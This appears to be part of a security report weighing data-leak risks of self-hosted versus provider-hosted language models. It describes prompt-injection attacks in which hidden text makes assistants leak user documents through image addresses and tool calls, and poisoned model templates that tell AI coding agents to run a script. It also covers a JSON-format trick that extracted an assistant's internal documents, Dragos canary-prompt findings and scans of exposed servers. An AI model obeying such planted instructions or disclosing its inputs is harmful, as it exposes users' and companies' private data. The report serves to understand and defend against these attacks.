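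ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes two models from one account that had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights, where model-running software never reads. On 26 November, an update from the account changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. Three models from another account had templates containing instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever a user typed a very common phrase.

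Düzgün's title overstates the harm by equating downloads with victims. The first two models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and copies from before 26 November lacked the command. Even copies with the command could do harm only if a person or an agent ran what the model printed. Dobler (2026) reports in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* that Hugging Face has since blocked all five models.

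Other confirmed cases involve ordinary malware that uses a model's name as bait. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that fake copies of Qwen2 ran a cryptocurrency miner, and that one of the most popular copies contained no neural network. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes a fake Llama model whose code stole login details. Hugging Face disabled 13 related repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

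That makes four known campaigns from October and November 2026. Two of them, involving five models, tampered with what a language model reads or writes. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a backdoor in a downloaded model's weights for any purpose, including stealing fine-tuning data. This is limited reassurance, because a scan for suspicious files and templates can't detect behaviour that someone has trained into the weights.

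All the known cases involved imitations or "uncensored" versions of well-known models, so a company could have avoided them by downloading the originals from their developers' own accounts. It would still have to trust the developers, who are the attackers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

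## Case reports from applications built on private models

A company that downloads an untampered model still needs software to assemble the model's input, display its replies and carry out its tool requests. A fault in that software can leak data even if the model is well trained. Most of the evidence comes from security researchers who attack a product, tell the vendor what they found and publish the steps. Their reports show how data can get out, but not how often anyone has stolen data that way.

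### A leak from a local chat program

Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, and it includes a desktop app for chatting with them. In May 2026 PromptArmor, a company that sells security monitoring, published *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities*, which describes how a malicious web page or file could make the app send a user's documents to an attacker.

In the demonstration, a user who had already uploaded documents asked the model for help with an online guide. The guide contained instructions in white, one-point type on a white background. The user couldn't see them, but the model read them with the rest of the page. The instructions led the model to open an address on the attacker's website with text from the user's documents added to the end, and the app never asked the user to approve anything. Opening an address sends it to the site's server,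 and servers routinely log the addresses they receive, so the attacker only had to read the log to get the text.

This version of the attack used the app's web search tool. PromptArmor names two other routes that rely only on how the app displays replies. The first is Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and images that chat models usually use to format their replies. To include an image, the model writes the image's address, and the app fetches the image as soon as the reply appears. Any private text in the address goes to the server with the request. The second route is HTML, the language of web pages, which can trigger the same kind of request. Because the app also displayed raw HTML, an attacker could cover its whole window with a fake login page that remained after the user quit and reopened the app.

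At the insurer, a repair shop's estimate could make the assistant end its summary with an invisible image whose address included the customer's phone number. Loading the image would record the number in the shop's log before the claims handler had finished reading what looked like an ordinary summary.

### Why the model's location made no difference

PromptArmor's *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* argues that the outcome would have been the same if the model had run on a company's own servers, on Amazon's cloud or on Alibaba's. It is right that the location made no difference, because the model only wrote text and the app made the request over the user's internet connection. Disconnecting the model's server from the internet wouldn't have stopped the leak through images either, if staff read the replies in a browser that could reach any website.

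The attack needs both a model that obeys the planted command and an app that handles the model's output insecurely, so fixing either one prevents the theft. PromptArmor calls the insecure handling the root cause and says the choice of model doesn't matter, but it does matter, since the red-teaming competitions found large differences between models. Still, an app is much easier to repair than a model. Whatever the model writes, the app's developers can prevent the theft by stripping dangerous elements from replies, displaying replies as plain text, or setting a content security policy, which restricts the sites a page can contact.

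llama.cpp, another program for running models locally, already has part of the repair. Its *fix* makes the chat page display raw HTML from the model as plain text. The change deliberately leaves valid Markdown alone, so it wouldn't by itself stop the app from fetching an image that the model had written in Markdown. No change to the display would stop a web tool from opening an attacker's address, so the developers also have to restrict the tool.

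Running a model locally keeps prompts away from outside providers, as PromptArmor acknowledges, so a provider's security breach or data retention terms can't expose them.

### How Ollama responded

PromptArmor reported the flaws to Ollama on 18 December 2025 and sent four reminders by 19 February 2026. It received no response and published its findings on 28 May.

CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, had a similar experience with two flaws in the automatic updater of Ollama for Windows. It notified the maintainers early, but they did not reply with details of the flaws or the affected versions. According to CERT Polska's *CVE-2026-42248* (2026), an attacker who could tamper with the updater's traffic could combine the flaws to install malicious software without the user noticing.

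Ollama may have fixed the chat app since then. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists no such fix in the releases from 29 October to 21 November 2026, but Ollama could have made one earlier or without announcing it. A company that uses the app should test it with a harmless image hosted on a server the company controls, and check whether the server receives a request.

### The same flaw in hosted products

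Hugging Face's chat service had the image flaw too. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* demonstrates an attack in which a user uploaded a file of quarterly revenue and costs, added a web page of customer reviews and asked how to win back an unhappy reviewer. Hidden instructions on the page made the model treat a picture of the company's finances as part of the answer. The model wrote an image address containing the figures, and the user's browser sent them to the attacker's server when it requested the one-pixel image. PromptArmor told Hugging Face on 1 December 2025 and again received no response.

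The email service Superhuman reacted faster to a report of a flaw in its assistant. Willison recounts that when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one untrusted email could make the assistant leak the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages. Superhuman's content security policy allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same domain and stores data sent in a web address, so the attacker could collect the emails with an ordinary Google form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

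Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* lists earlier examples of the same flaw in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM. GitHub fixed Copilot Chat by refusing to load images from untrusted sites. These products used different models from several companies, but all had an interface that gave the model both private and untrusted text and then loaded images from any address the model wrote. Shared weights therefore can't explain the flaw, and a company that builds a similar interface around its private model will have it too.

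### Twenty flaws in business software

PromptArmor has also published a list of 20 flaws that it found in business AI products, dated from December 2023 to August 2026, and reports that none of them "stemmed from where the model was hosted". For each flaw, the list names the part of the software that failed:

| Part that failed | Number of flaws | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Display of the model's output | 9 | Ollama, Hugging Face, Superhuman, Slack |
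| Human approval of the model's actions | 10 | Microsoft, Notion, Ramp, GitHub |
| Neither of these | 2 | Network limits in an Anthropic product, a browser agent in a Google one |

The numbers add up to 21 because a flaw in an IBM product involved both display and approval.

The approval failures matter because many companies rely on a person to catch a bad action, which protects data only if the software sends nothing until that person approves. Notion applied an edit containing outside content before the user had accepted it, so rejecting the edit came too late. In the finance company Ramp's spreadsheet tool, an attacker could exploit a weakness in the approval step for inserting formulas to extract financial models.

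The list is weaker evidence about private models than it may seem. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors vendors for such flaws, and it chose these 20 from the hundreds it says it has found. Most of the products are online services, and Ollama is the only one whose main purpose is to run models locally, so the list could hardly show whether local hosting prevents some leaks. The Ollama case is better evidence, because a locally run model's output still left the computer.

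### An assistant that disclosed its documents as data

A user can also get an assistant to disclose its own input without hidden instructions. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab tested a customer's support assistant before its public release. The first 129 attempts, which asked the assistant in many different ways to reveal something about itself, all failed.

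The testers then changed their approach and asked for the answer as raw JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, instead of prose. The first such request failed, but attempt 131 produced a leak. The testers eventually obtained the settings of the assistant's agents, the full text of its tool calls, its safety classifier's results and the support staff's internal procedures. They never obtained the system prompt, although they made more than 200 attempts in all.

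El Yadini attributes this to the system prompt, whose rules covered the user's question but not the model's answer. A customer who asks for information about a claim in JSON format is still asking about a claim, so the request doesn't resemble those the assistant was told to refuse. But the model already has the tool results and retrieved documents in its input, and the easiest way to answer in JSON is to copy them.

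Suppose Quarkslab had stopped after 129 failures. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the highest rate consistent with those failures at 95% confidence would be given by

(1 − *p*)<sup>129</sup> = 0.05

so *p* is about 2.3%. A report that put the success rate below 2.3% would have sounded reassuring, but it would have covered only one kind of attack. Once the testers had found a kind that worked, a small script was enough to collect the documents one subject at a time.

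Quarkslab doesn't know which model its customer used, so the case isn't direct evidence about private models. To publish the method, El Yadini built a replica of the assistant for an invented health insurer, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The replica passes the model's output to the user unchanged. El Yadini cautions that it demonstrates how the leak works but doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. Still, the explanation doesn't depend on where the model runs, so a private model with the same documents in its input could copy them just as easily.

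El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only lasting fix. A filter can detect a tool call or a document's metadata, but it will have more trouble detecting a staff procedure that the model has summarised or translated at the user's request. If customers shouldn't read a procedure, it's safer not to give it to their assistant.

### Checking permissions before retrieval

When someone asks the insurer's assistant a question, the retrieval software looks for passages on the same subject and adds them to the model's input. If it searches all the company's files, a junior handler's question about back injuries could bring up a colleague's medical claim. The system prompt can tell the model to keep such passages confidential, but the Quarkslab test shows that this instruction may do little to protect them.

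The alternative is to check the user's permissions first and search only the files they may open. The model then can't disclose the colleague's claim, because the claim never enters its input. But an application that searches under its own account, which can usually open everything, gives every user the same access.

Open WebUI, an interface that many people use with self-hosted models, failed to check file ownership in one place. According to Corgea's *Open WebUI*, a logged-in user could enter the identifier of another person's file where the program expected an image. The server loaded the file and passed it to the model, and the user could then ask the model to read it out. The attack involved no planted instructions, and the model did what an authorised user might reasonably ask of it, so a model more resistant to prompt injection would not have prevented the leak.

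A malicious estimate could still make the assistant send out a file that the handler is allowed to open, but the checks limit the loss to what that handler could see.

### Closing every way out

The simplest way to prevent an image leak is to stop the interface from contacting outside sites unless the user agrees. This shouldn't disrupt the insurer's work much, since its handlers rarely need images from outside servers in their summaries. PromptArmor suggests showing the user the full address before loading an image, although people who see such warnings every day may stop reading them.

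It is hard to clean a model's output everywhere an application displays it. AnythingLLM, an application for chatting with a company's documents, did so in every part of its interface except chart captions. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-41318* explains that an instruction in a shared document could therefore make the model write a caption containing code, which would run in the browser of every other user who opened the conversation. Version 1.12.1 fixed this. Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned* describes an audit of a medical chat in which a patient could make the site run code through the model's reply, because the site had no adequate content security policy. The code initially ran only in the patient's own conversation, but other errors in the site helped the auditors reach other users.

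Administrators can also block one route for leaking data and leave another open. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that sent out project tickets and internal documents even though the organisation had restricted web search. PromptArmor attributes the leak to two other routes: a tool that opens web addresses and the display of images in the chat.

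The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview let data out despite Lockdown Mode, a setting designed to contain leaks. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

Data can also leak through programs outside the assistant. Workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams automatically contact linked pages to show previews. If the insurer's assistant posts its summaries there, a link can leak data before anyone clicks on it, even if the assistant's own interface is safe. Blocking unapproved sites on the company's network would cover more of these routes than fixing each program separately. But the Superhuman case shows that an approved site can also collect data, so the list of approved sites has to be short, and someone has to check what each site allows its users to do.

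### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A company can also limit what the model is able to do. An assistant that only summarises estimates doesn't need to send email or run programs. One that looks up claims can use a tool that accepts a single claim number instead of any database command. These limits don't hinder staff who don't need the missing functions, but the company will want to relax more of them as the assistant's work becomes more varied.

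CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, goes further by separating the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. Suppose a handler asks the assistant to enter the total from an estimate in the claim file. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to open the estimate, find the total and save it. A second model reads the estimate, but has no tools and can only return a value. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks the call against rules, such as one that forbids sending text from a claim file to an unknown address.

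A command planted in the estimate can't add an email to this program, because the first model wrote the program without reading the estimate. It can still corrupt the value, for instance by making the second model return a total of £9,000 instead of £900. The design also makes some legitimate work harder. If the handler asks the assistant to do whatever a customer's letter requests, the first model can't plan the steps because it doesn't read the letter. The insurer would have to define the permitted requests in advance or have a person choose the next step. Training a model to ignore planted commands avoids this restriction, but the protection depends on the model recognising each attack.

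The record of where values came from is a form of taint tracking, an older security technique that follows untrusted data through a program. In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) recommends using it on the model's own output. A company would decide in advance which parts of its system the output must never influence, such as passwords or the list of approved sites, and software would enforce the decision. Mickens argues that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so a monitor that relies on that reasoning can never be completely reliable. This supports having a barrier that works without the monitor, but it doesn't show how well such barriers perform.

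### The incident record

Case reports are a poor guide to how common these leaks are. Researchers carried out the demonstrations against Ollama, Hugging Face and Superhuman, and Quarkslab was testing its own customer's system, so none of these cases was a theft by a real attacker.

OWASP, the software security foundation, compared experts' opinions with recorded incidents for the 2026 edition of its list of language-model risks, published on 4 August. This was the first edition to draw on a collection of actual incidents, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Cyber Security News reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. In ranking the risks, OWASP gave about 75% of the weight to a vote among practitioners and 25% to the incidents.

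Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's top ten because of the vote. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it would not have made the list if OWASP had counted only incidents. Disclosure of sensitive information ranked second, a position largely supported by both the vote and the incidents. It often happens without an attacker, when people enter confidential data that the system later shows to someone else.

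OWASP says few clean examples of injection reach the public databases because companies work hard to prevent it. That may be true, but the incident counts can't confirm it, since they would look much the same if attackers seldom used injection because stolen passwords were easier, or if victims seldom noticed it. The second possibility is plausible because a leak through an image can leave the user with a normal-looking reply and put the evidence in the attacker's log. The databases may also list some injections by their results, as data disclosures.

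A company can't see the attacker's log, but it can record every outside address that its assistant's interface and tools contact. For a claims assistant that should contact almost none, even one unfamiliar address would be worth investigating.

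## Measurements of exposed servers and breached providers

Security researchers have sent bait through AI providers to see whether anyone would steal it, and others have searched the internet for privately hosted models that strangers can reach. These measurements come a little closer than case reports to showing whether the insurer's claims files would be safer on its own machines or on a provider's, though neither settles the question.

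### The case for private hosting

A provider has to read a prompt to answer it, even if the customer encrypts the connection. It may also store the prompt, and customers can rarely check whether it does. If the insurer runs the model itself, no provider can keep, pass on or lose the claims letters. The insurer also decides which logs to keep and when to update the software.

Private hosting can also keep data in one country. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes the rules for staff of Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan. Staff may not enter confidential or personal information into generative AI, but they may use closed models on the government's own premises if the material's classification allows it and someone has confirmed that the environment is secure. Hong Kong's 2026 guide likewise tells government staff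 to keep classified and personal data out of external AI platforms.

Serving programs save work by caching intermediate results from recent prompts and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that reconstructs other users' prompts from the pattern of reuse. The insurer doesn't share its server with strangers, so normally only its staff could try this, and it would matter mainly if some handlers can open files that others can't.

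All of this applies only if the model runs in-house. Ollama, for instance, also offers a cloud mode that processes prompts on other machines.

### Bait in two million prompts

The best evidence for private hosting comes from Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), a study by the industrial security company Dragos. Between July and November, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique planted secrets, such as a web link or a key to an empty Amazon cloud account, so any use of a secret meant that someone had read that prompt. The team could look up which model and privacy setting the prompt had used.

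Many customers reach providers through a router, a service that passes each request to one of several companies. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how the team traced the routes that requests took. Requests included the address of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. The team also sent slightly faulty requests, because each router includes the next system's error message in its own. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that the team couldn't identify.

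Attackers had broken into three hosting providers, the first in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Dragos had sent the provider in the largest breach a couple of hundred Amazon keys, one per request, during a few short periods in late October, and the attackers stole every one of those requests. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that they tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more passwords and tried to add their own users so they could return later. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), the providers also handled real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied too.

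Some of the stolen requests had never reached a model because the provider had rejected them. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. If so, a promise not to store prompts could not have protected these requests. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked Zero Data Retention, a setting under which the provider agrees not to keep a prompt after answering it.

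### Prompts that travelled further than customers expected

Other data leaked without a break-in. On one online marketplace, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers, apparently individuals working from home, recorded the requests and tried the passwords in them. One router had been sending some of its customers' traffic to this marketplace without telling them, and has since told Dragos that it stopped.

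Systems at a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. They did so for about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or no retention. The same thing happened when the team sent prompts to US companies that resell the lab's models, so choosing an American provider didn't keep the data in America. China's rules forbid AI providers from unlawfully keeping records that identify users, but they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a foreign insurer whose prompts ended up in China could not rely on them.

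An automated system opening a link is weaker evidence of harm than a thief trying a key. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports an explanation from the Chinese developer MiniMax, which may or may not be the unnamed lab. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests, logged them and automatically opened some. Apart from that, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached third parties.

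One incident is harder to explain as routine scanning. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, someone posted the link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a log of web addresses would also have contained the full link. Still, someone had kept at least part of the prompt for more than three weeks.

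### What the providers admitted

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a particular model. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named its three providers, so the two groups may differ.

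KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026) summarises the accounts that three providers have published:

| Provider | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent put an access token in a public code repository, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts | Mainly from four days in June and July 2026 |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was running without its full security protections | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November 2026 |
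| Novita | A routing error sent some customers' requests to MiniMax's own service | No dates given |

Together AI's *Security event* describes the leaked prompts as a subset of those sent to one of its services, so most of its customers' prompts may have been unaffected.

With private hosting, the providers in all three leaks would have had no customer data to expose. But of the three mistakes, only Novita's depends on having an outside provider. The insurer's own staff could also publish an access token or put a server into use before securing it. The main difference is that a provider holds many customers' prompts in one place, which makes it a more rewarding target than a single insurer. A provider may also serve people who have never heard of it. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that the second security incident at the provider Fireworks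 AI exposed conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking application.

### Flaws in shared serving software

Some break-ins exploit software that private hosts use too. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attacker who used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source serving program, to run code on one of the company's servers. The attacker then downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved the chat histories of 18 AI agents. On 8 November the attacker could also have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including those sent in a confidential mode.

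If the insurer served its model with the same version of SGLang, its server would have had the same flaw. Hou and colleagues list earlier flaws, including one in Ollama that let attackers run code remotely and one in Open WebUI that let them upload arbitrary files.

Private hosting can still limit who can exploit such a flaw. A provider's servers have to handle requests from any paying customer, whereas the insurer's server only needs to accept them from its claims application. An attacker would first have to get into the insurer's network, which gives the insurer more time to install a fix. But when a provider fixes its servers, all its customers benefit at once, while the insurer has to notice the fix and install it itself.

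### Private servers on the public internet

Many self-hosted servers don't have the protection of a private network. Hou and colleagues looked for them with FOFA, a search engine that records services connected to the internet. They searched for the typical signs of 15 programs, such as a page title or the port number that Ollama normally uses, and manually checked a subset of the results. On 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services:

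| Program | Use | Services found |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models | 155,423 |
| Open WebUI | Chatting with models | 37,242 |
| Jan | Chatting with models | 28,445 |
| vLLM | Running models for many users | 6,077 |
| llama.cpp | Running models | 4,234 |
| AnythingLLM | Chatting about documents | 3,766 |
| Nine other programs | Various | 84,915 |

The total overstates the number of language models because it includes 29,057 services running Jupyter Notebook or FastAPI, general programming tools that people often use without a language model. Some of the servers are also private only in a limited sense, since 88,257 of the services were on Amazon's infrastructure. A company that rents a machine there controls the software but depends on Amazon to protect the hardware.

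Hou and colleagues then sent test requests to a sample from each group, chosen to give a margin of error of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the sample size is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

so a few hundred servers are enough even for a group as large as Ollama's. They found that strangers could often list a server's models or generate text without logging in. In certain configurations, the programs also allowed file uploads or let visitors run code on the server.

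Hou and colleagues point out that Ollama doesn't require a login by default, so an attacker who reaches an unprotected server may be able to steal its models. The insurer's fine-tuned weights may contain memorised claims, and a thief could also use them to develop better attacks on the assistant. Theft would hardly matter if the server held only an unmodified model that anyone can download.

### Testing what an attacker could do

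A server may reply to a request with only an error message or a login page, so a reply doesn't prove that it is open to attack. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services*, built a tool called LENS to tell the difference. LENS also uses FOFA, but removes duplicates and servers that no longer respond. It then tries known functions of each program and counts a function as exploitable only if the reply suggests that it worked.

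LENS covered 71,249 targets on 16 platforms. Of those that responded, 75% let outsiders use at least some functions without logging in. Liu and colleagues report rates of 20.2% for unauthenticated access to AnythingLLM and 60.6% for the abuse of default passwords in Dify, a tool for building AI applications. An attacker could use Dify's default password to log in to an exposed database and, in some versions, then run programs on the server. The study led to seven entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities, four of them rated critical.

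The rate for injection attacks on Ollama was 97%, but this can't be compared with the success rates of the red-teaming competitions, because Liu and colleagues measured whether a stranger could use the server's controls. Anyone who can reach those controls can copy, delete and create models. An attacker could replace the insurer's model with a version that already contains malicious instructions, without sending in an estimate, and training the original model to resist injection wouldn't prevent this.

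*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a more recent scan, in which researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. The other 98% were not necessarily open, because many web applications have their own login page instead. The three totals are not evidence that exposure fell between 2025 and 2026, because the researchers looked for different software and counted it differently.

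### What the scans miss

A scan finds only servers reachable from the internet. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger companies usually keep theirs behind firewalls or on private networks, and that individuals, research institutions and startups are more likely to skip these protections. If the insurer's server is on its internal network, none of these figures include it.

The 75% is therefore a share of exposed servers that responded, not of all private models. Let *e* be the share of private deployments that are exposed in this way. The share that strangers can use without logging in is then

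0.75 × *e*

If 1% of deployments are exposed, the result is 0.75%, and if 20% are, it is 15%. Nobody has measured *e*, because that would require a list of private deployments that includes the hidden ones.

Some exposed servers are test machines, or decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. Decoys probably distort the totals more than the percentages. If a tenth of the responding servers were decoys and all of them were open, the share of genuine servers that were open would still be (75 − 10)/90, or about 72%. Idle machines may matter more. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier Cisco study that found over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, of which only 214 were running a model that answered requests. An attacker can still misuse an idle server's computing power, but the server may hold no private data to steal.

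These scans also don't measure theft. An open server may contain customer files that nobody has ever taken.

### What the bait misses

Dragos measured actual theft, but could detect it only when someone used a stolen secret. If a thief has a 1% chance of trying each stolen key, independently of the others, stealing 200 prompts gives an 87% chance of detection, while stealing five gives only 5%. Bait therefore exposes wholesale copying more reliably than selective theft. A thief who wanted claimants' medical details and ignored the keys would have gone undetected, however many prompts they stole.

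Dividing three breaches by two million prompts would not give a useful risk per prompt either, because the prompts were not independent trials. One break-in can expose everything a provider receives for days. A customer's risk depends mainly on which providers handle its requests and for how long. It also depends on how those requests reach them. Many of the worst findings involved resellers or requests forwarded without the customer's knowledge.

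Neither kind of study measures how likely an organisation is to lose data in a given year. The scans count places where data could be stolen, among an unknown fraction of private hosts, and Dragos counted only the thefts it could see. So nobody can yet show with numbers whether private hosting removes more leakage risk than it adds.

### Acting without a ranking

Private hosting would add the risk of an exposed server and remove the risk of a breached provider, and the insurer has far more control over the first. It can check from outside its network whether its model server responds, and close the connection if it does. It has no comparable way to inspect a provider, and even the three breached providers didn't know that attackers were in their systems. This favours private hosting for a company that already has people to secure its servers.

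Dragos itself is more cautious and thinks that, for most teams, self-hosting only makes sense for the most sensitive work. The cheapest complete machine on its list costs $6,950, and paying someone to maintain it would probably cost much more. A company that stays with a provider can reduce its exposure by dealing directly with the firm that runs the model. This avoids the hidden routers and resellers but doesn't protect against a breach at the provider.

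Dragos also recommends that developers plant fake credentials in the prompts they send and treat any use of them as an incident. The insurer could do the same by planting a few fake keys in the claims files and server logs on its own machines. Unlike a scan, these could reveal a thief already inside its network.
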